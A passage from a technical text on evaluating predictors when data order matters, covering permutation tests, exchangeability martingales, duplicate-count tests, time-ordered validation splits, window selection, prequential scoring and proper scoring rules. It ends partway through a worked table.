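The classifier also doesn't detect dependence between neighbouring observations. In a long weather record, wet days are about as common in the first half as in the second, so one day's weather doesn't show which half it came from.

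### Shuffling the losses

A permutation test checks whether the predictor's errors depend on time. The evaluator trains the predictor on earlier data, freezes it, and lists its losses on the test cases in time order. The evaluator then chooses a statistic, such as the average loss in the second half minus the average in the first, and recomputes it after shuffling the losses many times. If the losses are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so the true order should rarely give a more extreme value than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

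Suppose a predictor gets three cases right and then three wrong. If the results are exchangeable, all 20 possible orders are equally likely, and only one puts all the mistakes at the end. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the results are exchangeable, is therefore 1/20, or 5%. If a predictor instead makes 40 mistakes in the first half of 1,000 cases and 60 in the second, about 2% of shuffles put 60 or more mistakes in the second half.

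The test detects only what its statistic measures. Comparing the two halves of the sequence misses a spike in errors that straddles the midpoint, or a rise and fall that repeats every year. The evaluator has to pick the statistic before looking at the losses, because someone who tries ten will often find one that looks significant.

Dependence between losses can also trigger a rejection. If a model forecasts the next 96 hours and makes a new forecast every hour, consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target hours. One unusual day then raises dozens of neighbouring losses, and the test counts them as separate mistakes. Harel and colleagues suggest shuffling whole blocks of cases when neighbouring cases are dependent.

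A permutation test is valid when run once on a fixed set of losses. If an evaluator runs it at the 5% level on each week's new losses, and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%.

### Betting against exchangeability

Exchangeability martingales test whether the order of the data matters. A martingale models a gambler's capital in a fair game, where the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital, whatever has happened so far. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman published the method in 2003, and Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues improved it in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012).

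Each new item first gets a score for how strange it is compared with the items so far. For labelled images, Fedorova and colleagues divide the distance to the nearest image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. An image labelled 4 that looks more like the 9s than the other 4s gets a high score.

Ranking the new item's score against the earlier ones then gives a p-value. If the new item is the tenth and three of the earlier nine are stranger, its p-value is a random number between 0.3 and 0.4. If the items are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The p-values are then also independent, even if the items are not.

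An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each item, the gambler chooses a function that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. After the item, the gambler multiplies the capital by the function's value at the new p-value. One possible choice is 1/(2√p), which increases the capital when p is below 0.25, so the gambler gains if new items tend to look strange. The table shows a gambler who does not bet on the first 100 items and then bets this way on the next six.

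| Item | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 102 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 103 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 104 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 105 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 9.77 |
| 106 | 0.01 | 5 | 48.83 |

The evaluator rejects exchangeability as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, which this gambler passes at item 106. The justification is Ville's inequality, proved in 1939. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the expected capital is still 1, and a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt therefore reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20. This holds however long the game lasts, so the evaluator can check after every item. (Likelihood ratios between two forecasters behave like this capital, and can serve as evidence in the same way.)

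Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on USPS, a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits from US postcodes, and on 6,435 small patches of a satellite picture, each labelled by type. They compared two gamblers. The first always bets on small p-values, using a mixture of functions like the one above. The second, which they call the plug-in martingale, estimates the distribution of the p-values so far and bets that it will continue.

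| Data | Final capital, small p-values only | Final capital, plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| USPS, original order | 20 billion | 390 million |
| Satellite, original order | 560 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Satellite, first 1,000 items | 0.013 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Either data set, shuffled | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

Both gamblers easily rejected exchangeability on the USPS data. On the satellite data, many p-values clustered away from 0, so the first gambler kept losing and had found no evidence against exchangeability after 1,000 items. By then the plug-in gambler, betting on the same p-values, had overwhelming evidence against it.

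Other ways of betting also miss some changes. The Simple Jumper, a popular and fast method, bets that the average p-value will move away from one half. If a change produces more very strange items and also more very ordinary ones, the average may not move, and the bets earn nothing. This happens in *Exchangeability testing on a fixed dataset*, an example in the documentation of the Python library MAPIE. It applies six tests to data with an abrupt shift, and only the Simple Jumper fails to reject exchangeability.

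*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) extends the jumper to deal with this. It adds bets such as 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1), which, for a positive ε, gain capital when p-values cluster near 0 and 1. The paper tests the method on 6,497 wines with quality ratings, using a model trained on white wines and a stream that switches to reds. The old method needed a median of 86 red wines to reach a capital of 100, and the new one needed 83, so the gain at this usual threshold was tiny. At a threshold of one million, the medians were 165 and 141. The model's average error was 0.49 quality points on the whites and 0.81 on the reds.

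Capital lost in quiet periods also delays an alarm, because the gambler has to win it back after a change. If the p-values are uniform, a gambler who always bets 1/(2√p) typically loses about 18% of the capital per item and has almost nothing left after a hundred. The same paper recommends splitting the capital among several strategies, one of which never bets, so the total can't fall below a fixed share of the starting amount. The average of several martingales is also a martingale, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

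The 1/α threshold is also conservative. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates lower thresholds that detect changes sooner. A threshold tuned for 200 items gives about the intended false-alarm rate over those items, but the rate rises above the intended level if monitoring continues.

Some changes leave the p-values uniform, so no betting strategy can detect them. The jump of x to 20 and y to 10 is an example if the strangeness score depends only on how far y is from its forecast. Hallberg Szabadváry argues that this is partly reassuring, because the forecasts remain valid. With the smaller shift, in which x and y both moved to 2, the Simple Jumper's capital passed 10²⁵⁵.

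An alarm may also sound when forecasts have not become worse. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a monitor for 96-step forecasts with a 5% false-alarm limit, in a setting where nothing changed. The monitor sounded in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no outcomes, which is within the limit, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. These alarms correctly detect that the overlapping errors are not exchangeable, but they are no reason to retrain the model. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee.

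Han and colleagues also found the opposite problem in models that update themselves. After a lasting change, the updates brought the errors back to normal within one forecast horizon, so monitoring those errors did not reveal the change. A frozen copy of the model still had high errors, so keeping one is useful for monitoring.

### Shuffled data that still mislead

All the checks so far need the data in its original order. A shuffled file will pass them even if the original order mattered. A score on shuffled data can also be badly wrong for a reason unrelated to time.

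Hutter considers a data set that contains three copies of every item. An evaluator shuffles it and holds out 10% as a test set. The chance that both other copies of a test item are also in the test set is about 1%, so about 99% of test items have a copy in the training set. A predictor that only memorises its training data therefore scores almost perfectly on the test set but fails on new items.

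Data collected from the internet contain many copies of the same material, and benchmarks built from tables contain them too. *TabReD* reports that a widely used data set for predicting the number of comments on Facebook posts includes the same material at different times. After a random split, a model that looks up similar training cases benefited from these repeats and appeared far better than the other models.

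Some repeats are legitimate. Short search queries recur naturally, and those in next month's traffic will often match old ones, so a test set can fairly repeat some training queries. Hutter's test checks whether the repeats in a shuffled data set could have come from independent draws.

Shuffling removes any information in the order, and the test ignores the content of the items, so it can use only how often each item occurs. It counts how many different items appear exactly once, exactly twice, and so on. If the draws are independent, the number of times a given item appears roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so these counts should vary smoothly. For example, if some items appear three times by chance, others should appear once, twice and four times.

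Among n independent draws, the expected number of distinct items that appear exactly k times is at most about n × (k − 1)^(k−1) × e^−(k−1) / k!, which is about 0.09n for k = 3. If a file of 3,000 rows contains 1,000 items three times each, the rows were not drawn independently, because independent draws would produce at most about 271 such items on average, and that count would typically vary by only about 16.

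The test can't reject if every item is different. Independent draws from a continuous distribution, such as exact weights, never repeat, so a test that rejected whenever all items differ would always reject those draws and would be invalid. Strongly dependent measurements usually don't repeat exactly either, so a test that only counts copies can't distinguish them from independent draws.

This is a serious limitation because many copies are inexact, such as a cropped or compressed photo, or a text that quotes most of an article. When Hutter simulated data with altered copies, his tests failed to detect them. He suggests grouping similar items before counting, but then someone has to decide how similar items must be to belong in the same group. He doubts that there is a general answer, and gives the example of a document that quotes another word for word.

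### What passing the checks can't establish

A rejection is evidence that the order mattered, or that the draws were dependent, in the data collected so far. Failing to reject is much weaker evidence that the data are exchangeable. MAPIE's example prints "True" for exchangeability whenever a test fails to reject, and the jumper test prints "True" even for the shifted data. A test can also miss a change that has already happened when the record is short. Even in the wine experiment, where every wine after the switch was red, the test typically needed more than 80 of them to raise the alarm.

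No amount of data can show that exchangeability will hold next month. Two processes could produce identical data until 31 December, after which one continues as before and the other changes. Any test on the December data would give the same result for both. Anyone who expects January to resemble December therefore needs a reason from outside the data, such as knowing that the same machine will produce the items with the same settings.

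## Test splits that keep the time order

When the order of the data matters or might matter, an evaluator can hold out later cases instead of a random selection. The predictor then has to extrapolate, as it will in use. But the held-out cases are still in the past, so the predictor's score on them is a good guide to its future performance only if the change from the training period to the test period resembles the change from today to the period when it will be used.

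### A single last block

The simplest procedure is a single chronological split, which often uses the first 70% to 90% of the record for training. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, describe this as common practice in traditional forecasting and point out that it doesn't make full use of the data. A single split needs only one training run, so it suits models that take a lot of compute to train and records long enough for the test block to contain many cases.

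The test block should last about as long as the predictor will be used before it is retrained. If a shop retrains its sales model every month, a year-long test block mostly measures forecasts from a model several months out of date, which the shop would never use.

The evaluator also has to assume that the last block is typical of what comes next. If the last block for a sales model is December, the score measures how well the model forecasts Christmas sales. One block is also not enough to estimate how much the score varies between periods.

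### Rolling origins

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test at several cut-offs. The evaluator trains on the data up to the first cut-off, tests on the block that follows, moves the cut-off to the end of that block, and repeats. The training window can grow to include all earlier data, or slide to keep a fixed number of recent cases. A growing window makes sense if old data still help, and a sliding window if old data have become misleading. The evaluator should use the same window rule in the test as in later use.

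Evaluating at several cut-offs requires a training run for each, but it gives several scores and relies on a weaker assumption than exchangeability. The data may change, as long as the next block differs from its training data about as much as the earlier test blocks differed from theirs.

In the demand example, demand rises by one unit a day and the forecast for every day is the training average. Suppose the analyst sets cut-offs at days 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 and tests on the ten days after each. With a growing window, the errors are 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. Their average, 40, is a poor estimate of the error on days 101 to 110, which will be 55 if demand keeps rising. The errors increase by 5 from each cut-off to the next, and continuing that pattern gives 55, so it helps to look at the scores in order before averaging them.

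With a sliding window of 50 days, the error is 30 at every cut-off and will be 30 again on days 101 to 110. Demand is still non-stationary, but the forecast always lags it by the same amount, so the errors don't change from block to block. If demand started to rise faster, this estimate would fail too.

### Leaving a gap

Some evaluators leave a gap between the training and test data, both to limit leakage between neighbouring time points and because outcomes often arrive late. Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers will default within a year. When it makes a prediction, it doesn't yet know how the loans of the past twelve months will turn out. Training on loans issued up to the day before the test block would therefore use outcomes the bank didn't have at the time. A one-year gap reproduces the real delay.

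If outcomes arrive immediately, a time-ordered test may need no gap, because yesterday's value will also be available when the predictor is in use. An unnecessary gap makes the score too pessimistic when the data are drifting. In the demand example, a ten-day gap raises the sliding-window error from 30 to 40. The evaluator also has to assume that the delay in use will be as long as the gap.

### Blocked cross-validation

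In K-fold cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles the cases, divides them into K equal parts called folds, and holds out each fold in turn while training on the others. Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of time, and only the cases at its edges have close neighbours in the training set. A variant called hv-blocked cross-validation removes those neighbours from the training set.

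One can also keep random folds and drop every training case close to a test case, but this can leave little to train on. With ten folds and a margin of ten cases on each side, a training case is kept only if none of its 20 neighbours is in the test fold, which has a probability of about 12%.

Blocked cross-validation is attractive when the record is short because it tests on every case. But for every fold except the last, the training data include cases from after the test block, so the predictor fills a gap in the record instead of predicting past its end. The evaluator has to assume that the process stayed the same, or that it changes back and forth so that the future will look like some part of the past. In the demand example, blocked cross-validation with ten folds gives an error of 28, barely more than the 25 from a random split.

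### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Some time series don't need a split that keeps the time order. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that ordinary K-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. An autoregressive model predicts the next value only from the last few values, so each case is a row containing those values and the one that followed. Neighbouring rows overlap, but if the model captures all the dependence in the series, the error in each row is new noise. The errors in the training rows then don't help predict the error in a test row, so the rows can be shuffled.

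In the weather series, for example, each day is the same as the day before with probability 0.9. The rule "same as yesterday" is autoregressive, and its errors are independent. It is right about 90% of the time, both on a random split and when predicting tomorrow. The rule that copies the nearest training day is not autoregressive, because it uses dates and may copy from the day after the one it is predicting. Its score on a random split was therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on later days.

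The errors are uncorrelated if, for example, the model includes enough past values to contain a more suitable model as a special case. An evaluator can check this with the *CVar* function, documented by Caceres and Hyndman, in the R package *forecast*. It cross-validates an autoregressive model with random or blocked folds and applies the Ljung-Box test for correlation between errors at different distances in time.

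The result also relies on stationarity, as Schnaubelt (2019) points out in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*. A model can have uncorrelated errors throughout the record and still fail next month if the relationship between past and future values changes.

### How the procedures compare on real series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 procedures for estimating a model's error, using 62 real series that included hourly air quality, daily river flows and share prices. They applied each procedure to the first 70% of each series, then retrained the model on that whole 70% and measured its error on the last 30%. They ranked the procedures by how close their estimates came to the measured error.

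Repeated holdout, a form of rolling-origin evaluation with random cut-offs, performed best on average. It drew ten cut-offs and, for each one, trained on a stretch before the cut-off equal to 60% of the data and tested on the next 10%. Testing once on a single block at the end of the series was also among the best procedures. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered procedures tended to overestimate it.

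The results differed between stationary and non-stationary series. A statistical test classed 31 series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the stationary series, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, shuffled cross-validation was one of the worst methods, while repeated holdout and the single last block were the best.

Cerqueira and colleagues also simulated three kinds of stationary series, generating 1,000 series of 200 values for each kind. Cross-validation generally beat testing on only the last block for all three, as in earlier studies. Rolling-origin evaluation in blocks beat cross-validation on one kind and came last on another. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured cross-validation partly because it got an estimate from every fold, while the time-ordered approach got only one.

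The 62 series are weaker evidence than 62 independent series would be, because 13 come from one set of air-quality measurements in an Italian city and ten are share prices of aerospace companies. Ranks also don't show how large the differences were. The stationarity test came after trends were removed, so nine of the ten share-price series count as stationary.

In a rolling-origin test with ten blocks and a growing window, the first model trains on only a tenth of the data, so it will usually be worse than the final model. This probably helps explain why these procedures overestimated the error. Starting at a later cut-off reduces the problem.

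### Why stationary and changing series give different answers

Schnaubelt used simulations to test how different kinds of change affect error estimates. Each series had 10,000 values, each depending on up to five earlier ones. One feature, such as the average or the strength of this dependence, changed slowly over time. He estimated a model's error from the first 80% of the series and compared the estimate with the actual error on the last 20%, repeating this 1,000 times for each kind of change.

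The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the estimated and actual error for linear regression. The error is the percentage of variance that the model fails to explain, so the gaps are in percentage points.

| Procedure | No change | Dependence weakens by 10% | Dependence jumps at random | Dependence rises and falls | Average drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 1.8 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 15.2 |
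| Blocked cross-validation | 1.8 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Growing window, next block | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Sliding window, next block | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Growing window, all later data | 2.0 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Last 10% only | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.9 |

Cross-validation was best when nothing changed. It was also best when the dependence rose and fell in a regular cycle, because the future then resembled parts of the past. Time-ordered procedures did better when the dependence weakened or jumped. When the average drifted, only shuffled cross-validation was much worse than the rest. Dropping five cases on each side of the test block made almost no difference to blocked cross-validation.

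In the simplest autoregressive series, each value is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise, so even a perfect forecaster can explain only a share φ² of the variance. If φ falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.5 over the record and then stays there, perfect forecasts explain about 30% of the variance over the whole record, 25.5% over its last tenth, and 25% afterwards. Cross-validation averages over the whole record, so its score is about 5 percentage points too high for forecasts made after the record ends. The score on the last tenth is only half a point too high, but it is noisier because it comes from a tenth as many test cases. If φ never changes, every part of the record represents the future equally well, so testing on more cases makes the score more reliable.

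Changes also affect the fitted model. By Schnaubelt's approximation, if a model is fitted when the coefficient is 0.6 and tested when it is 0.5, the change lowers its R² by the square of the difference, 0.01. Estimating the coefficient from n cases lowers R² by a further (1 − 0.6²)/n. With more than 64 training cases, the change lowers R² more than the estimation does. Extra data from the same period reduce only the loss from estimation.

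This is why the best procedure also depends on the length of the series. When the dependence weakened by 10%, cross-validation gave the best estimates for series shorter than about 2,000 values, and the last block gave the best estimates for the longest series, which had up to 50,000 values. With the length fixed at 10,000 values, cross-validation and rolling origins differed little until the dependence weakened by about 6%. Rolling origins were then best up to about 18%, and the last block was best beyond that. Cerqueira and colleagues found no noticeable effect of length between 100 and 3,000 values, but they varied length only on stationary series, where old data do no harm.

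Schnaubelt also tested the procedures on shares from the S&P 500 index of large US companies, using 1,000 samples, each with about five years of daily returns for 250 shares. He trained models to predict whether a share would do better than the median share that day. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, shuffled cross-validation overstated the accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on average. Training on a growing window and testing on all later data overstated it by 0.2 points. Models for this kind of task are typically right about 54% of the time, so 0.9 points is more than a fifth of their advantage over random guessing.

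### How far back to look

An evaluator who wants to know a predictor's loss now, not its average over the whole record, has to decide how many recent losses to average. Suppose the expected loss rises by 0.05 per step, and each observed loss differs from its expected value by independent noise with variance 1. The mean of the last w losses has a variance of 1/w. Those losses are between 1 and w steps older than the next one, or (w + 1)/2 steps on average, so their mean is too low by 0.05(w + 1)/2. As an estimate of the next expected loss, it has an expected squared error of

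1/w + (0.05(w + 1)/2)²

| Window w | Error from noise | Error from old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.023 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.276 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 6.376 | 6.4 |

The best window is 9. Averaging 100 losses removes nearly all the noise, but the squared error is 37 times as large.

The best window length is proportional to the drift to the power −2/3, so it grows as the drift slows. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives the same rate for any series whose expected loss changes by at most a fixed amount per step. If the drift in the example were eight times slower, the best window would be about four times as long, at 37 losses, with a squared error of 0.04.

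Misjudging the rate of drift increases the error, especially when it leads to a window that is too long. In the slow series, a window of 9 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.11. In the fast series, a window of 37 raises it from 0.17 to 0.93.

Knowing the shape of the drift helps a lot. An evaluator who knew that the loss was rising linearly could fit a line to the last 100 losses and extend it by one step, with a squared error of 0.04. If the rise stopped, the extended line would be wrong.

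Choosing between two predictors may require a much longer window than estimating the loss of either. Suppose both expected losses rise by 0.05 per step, but one is always 0.3 higher. The difference between them doesn't drift, so all 100 steps are useful for comparing the predictors. If the noise in the two losses is independent, the average difference has a standard error of 0.14 over 100 steps, which is small enough to detect the 0.3 gap, but 0.47 over 9 steps, which is too large.

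### Choosing the window from the data

In practice nobody knows the drift. Han, Huang and Wang estimate its effect by comparing long windows with short ones. In the example, the average of the last 100 losses would be about 2.25 lower than the average of the last 10. If the margin for noise is two standard errors, it is 0.2 for the long window and 0.63 for the short one, so noise can account for a difference of about 0.83. The method attributes the remaining 1.42 to old data and adds it to the long window's margin, for a total of 1.62. If the average over the window of 10 differs from those over all shorter windows by no more than noise can explain, its total is only 0.63. The method picks the window with the lowest total. Han, Huang and Wang prove that the chosen window's error is close to that of the best window, up to a logarithmic factor, if the data from different periods are independent.

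They tested the method on two real data sets, using it to choose between models trained on different amounts of history. The models estimated each week's share of machine-learning preprints that mentioned deep learning, and predicted the prices of flats in Dubai from month to month. Among fixed validation windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods, the best was 64 weeks for the preprints and 4 months for the flats. The adaptive method's error was close to the best window's for the flats (0.071 against 0.069), but about 40% higher than the best window's for the preprints. A fixed window of 16 periods did as well as the adaptive method on both data sets, though nobody could have known that in advance.

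*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't require choosing a window. It applies a wavelet transform, which rewrites the sequence as a set of differences between stretches of various lengths. It then shrinks all the differences towards zero, which removes those small enough to be noise, and rebuilds the latest value from what remains. With the simplest wavelets, its guarantees match those of the best window-based methods. More complex wavelets can also follow trends, like the fitted line in the example, but their guarantees aren't always as good.

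#### ATOMS

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the window-based method to choose a type of model and its training window together. The two choices interact because a flexible model needs more data, which means using older data. They predicted the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. During the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, a linear model trained on the last 64 months beat a random forest trained on all earlier data in more than half of the industries.

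Their algorithm, ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), works as follows each month:

1. It sets aside a random 20% of the trading days in every past month for validation.
2. It trains random forests and several kinds of linear model on the remaining days, with training windows ranging from one month to the whole history.
3. It picks one model at random and compares it with each of the others on the validation days. For each pair, it chooses how far back to look by applying the method of Han, Huang and Wang to the difference between the two losses.
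4. The models that beat the randomly chosen one go on to the next round. When none does, the randomly chosen model wins.

The table compares the R² of the monthly forecasts, averaged over the industries, with the results of choosing between the same models using a fixed validation window. R² is measured relative to always predicting a return of zero.

| Choice of model | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
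|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, last 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

The best fixed window was different in each recession, and ATOMS did better than every fixed window in all three. Its lead over the best one was only 0.002 in the two later recessions. The lead was larger in 1990, but that period covers only five months. The algorithm chooses its model using validation days that lie among the training days, so this step doesn't use a time-ordered split. The R² values in the table are still from a time-ordered split, because they are computed on the month after each choice.

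#### RIDER

An analyst can give old data less weight instead of dropping it at a fixed cutoff. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) does this for training with a method called RIDER (Risk Minimization under Dynamically Evolving Regimes). RIDER minimises a weighted sum of the average losses in each past period, with weights that add up to 1, whereas ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) counts every training case equally.

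In their model, each period's data come from a randomly disturbed version of one underlying distribution. The disturbances may be correlated over time, but their statistical behaviour doesn't change. The best weights depend on how noisy each period's sample is and how much the distribution shifts. If sampling noise dominates, it is best to pool all the data. If the shifts dominate, it may be best to put most of the weight on the latest period or to reduce the weights exponentially with age, depending on how the disturbances are correlated.

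RIDER can estimate the weights by finding the weighted combination of past periods' averages, such as those of the input variables, that best predicts the next period's averages. Jeong and colleagues used this to forecast the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, refitting the model every week from 2006 to 2012. RIDER had lower errors than equal weights or training on the last ten weeks alone, but it did no better than exponential weights with a tuned half-life. Its estimated weights looked much like exponential ones.

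They also tried RIDER on a collection of American yearbook portraits, using models trained on older photos to classify people's gender in photos taken after 1970. They refitted the last layer of neural networks that others had trained in 11 different ways. Accuracy rose for ten of the 11 (from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary ERM) and fell slightly for the other. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points for ordinary ERM.

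Assuming that the disturbances behave the same way throughout is much weaker than assuming exchangeability, but it can also fail. For example, weights that suited several calm years may be wrong in the first weeks of a crisis.

An evaluator who uses any of these methods has to rerun it at each cut-off, using only the data available by then. Trying ten windows on the whole record and reporting the best score would make the result look too good, for the same reason that reusing a test set does.

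## Prequential scoring: predict, score, then learn

Prequential scoring, whose name joins "predictive" and "sequential", is rolling-origin evaluation with single-item test blocks, starting at the beginning of the record. The predictor forecasts each item from the earlier ones, receives a score, and then learns from the item. Rolling origins usually require the analyst to choose the first cut-off and the length of each test block, but this setup removes most of those choices.

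Philip Dawid, a statistician at University College London, proposed the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), taking much of it from weather forecasting. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says meteorologists' ideas about judging forecasts seemed much more sensible to him than what statisticians were doing. He also complains that nearly all of statistics and machine learning still treats data as "a bag of exchangeable goodies".

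### The protocol

The evaluator starts with a total loss of zero and goes through the items in order. For each one:

1. The forecaster issues a forecast, using only the earlier items.
2. The evaluator observes the item.
3. The evaluator adds the forecast's loss to the total.
4. The forecaster learns from the item.

The forecast can be a single number, a probability distribution or an action. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls the condition in step 1 "no peeping". Like holding data out, it ensures that each item is new to the forecaster when it is scored. The item then becomes training data, so every item is used for both testing and training.

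The total measures a learning procedure rather than a frozen model. For example, Laplace's rule gives a 1 a probability of (s + 1)/(t + 2) after s ones in t items. On the sequence 11110000, a version that stops learning after the first four items gives each of the zeros a probability of 1/6, while a version that keeps learning gives them 1/6, 2/7, 3/8 and 4/9. Someone who plans to update a predictor as data arrive needs the score of the version that keeps learning. Leaving out step 4 after the training period gives the score of the version that stops, which is the one needed for a model that will be trained once and used unchanged for a year.

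### Judging only the forecasts that were made

Dawid's weak prequential principle holds that the evaluation of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that occurred, not on what it would have forecast for other sequences.

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, describe natural criteria that break the prequential principle. One compares the proportion of ones with the average marginal probability, where the marginal probability at each position is the chance of a 1 that the forecaster would have stated before the sequence began.

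Suppose forecaster A gives the first item a 0.5 probability of being 1, then always gives a repeat of the last outcome a probability of 0.8. Forecaster B does the same if the first item is a 1, but if it is a 0, B gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 from then on. On the sequence 11110000, A and B issue identical forecasts. A's marginal probabilities of a 1 are all 0.5, which matches the proportion of ones. B's average 0.72, so B does badly if we compare marginal probabilities with that proportion, but only because the marginals include the forecasts B would have made if the first item had been a 0.

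Ordinary p-values can break the principle too, because they take in results more extreme than the observed one and so usually depend on what the forecaster would have said about sequences that did not occur. Dawid and Vovk found that for many useful tests this dependence fades as the record grows, a property they call the strong prequential principle. Suppose a year of daily rain forecasts adds up to 120 expected wet days, and the sum of p(1 − p) over all the forecasts p is 60. If the forecasts are right, the number of wet days should be within about √60, or 7.7 days, of 120 in most years. A year with 150 wet days is 3.9 standard deviations away, which is strong evidence against the forecasts. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the forecaster produced them. (Passing such a test shows little skill, because a forecaster can pass by repeating the long-run frequency of rain every day.)

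The principle has limits. Someone who learns that a forecaster had access to the answers has good reason to distrust its record, even though the record hasn't changed. In the *Conversation*, Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" and describes it as a meta-principle. He adds that the theory depends on forecasting one step ahead. If a forecaster predicts a week ahead every day, the results depend on assumptions about the process behind the data, and he says he doesn't know what to do about that. These daily forecasts overlap, like the 96-hour forecasts in the monitoring simulation.

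### Scoring rules that favour honest probabilities

If the forecasts are probabilities, the loss must give the forecaster no reason to exaggerate. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution it believes. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other distribution gives a worse expected score.

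The Brier score and log loss are the usual examples for yes-or-no events. If q is the stated probability of a yes, the Brier score is (q − 1)² after a yes and q² after a no. Log loss is −log₂ q after a yes and −log₂(1 − q) after a no. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the Brier score dates from 1950 and the strict propriety of log loss from 1952.

The table shows the expected losses of a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7, for different reported probabilities q. For comparison, it includes absolute error, which is 1 − q when it rains and q when it doesn't.

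| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster minimizes its expected loss under the first two rules by reporting the probabilities it believes. Absolute error is improper for probabilities because the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

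Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a loss of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. Log loss works similarly, but the penalty for misstating p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

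*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, the one with additional information gets the better expected score.

Log loss and the Brier score differ most for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, forecasting 0.001 instead raises the expected Brier score by only 0.8%, but the expected log loss by 25%. In *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, Madani (2024) prefers log loss to quadratic loss for scoring predictors of endless streams, such as the Unix commands that a user types, where common and rare items occur together and new ones keep appearing.

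Total log loss becomes infinite if even one event happens that the forecaster gave a probability of zero. Evaluators often avoid this by setting a floor on the probabilities they score, but a floor makes the rule improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves this for a floor of 0.001. For example, if the true probability of an event is 0.0005, a forecast of 0 gets the same loss as a forecast of 0.0005 when the event happens, and a slightly lower loss when it doesn't. Madani also uses a bounded version of log loss, and shows when it remains approximately proper.

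### Eight items in two orders

Here are the log losses of two forecasters on the sequence 11110000, along with the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred. The first forecaster uses Laplace's rule. The second, forecaster A, gives a repeat a probability of 0.8.

| Item | Outcome | Laplace: probability | Laplace: bits | Repeat: probability | Repeat: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
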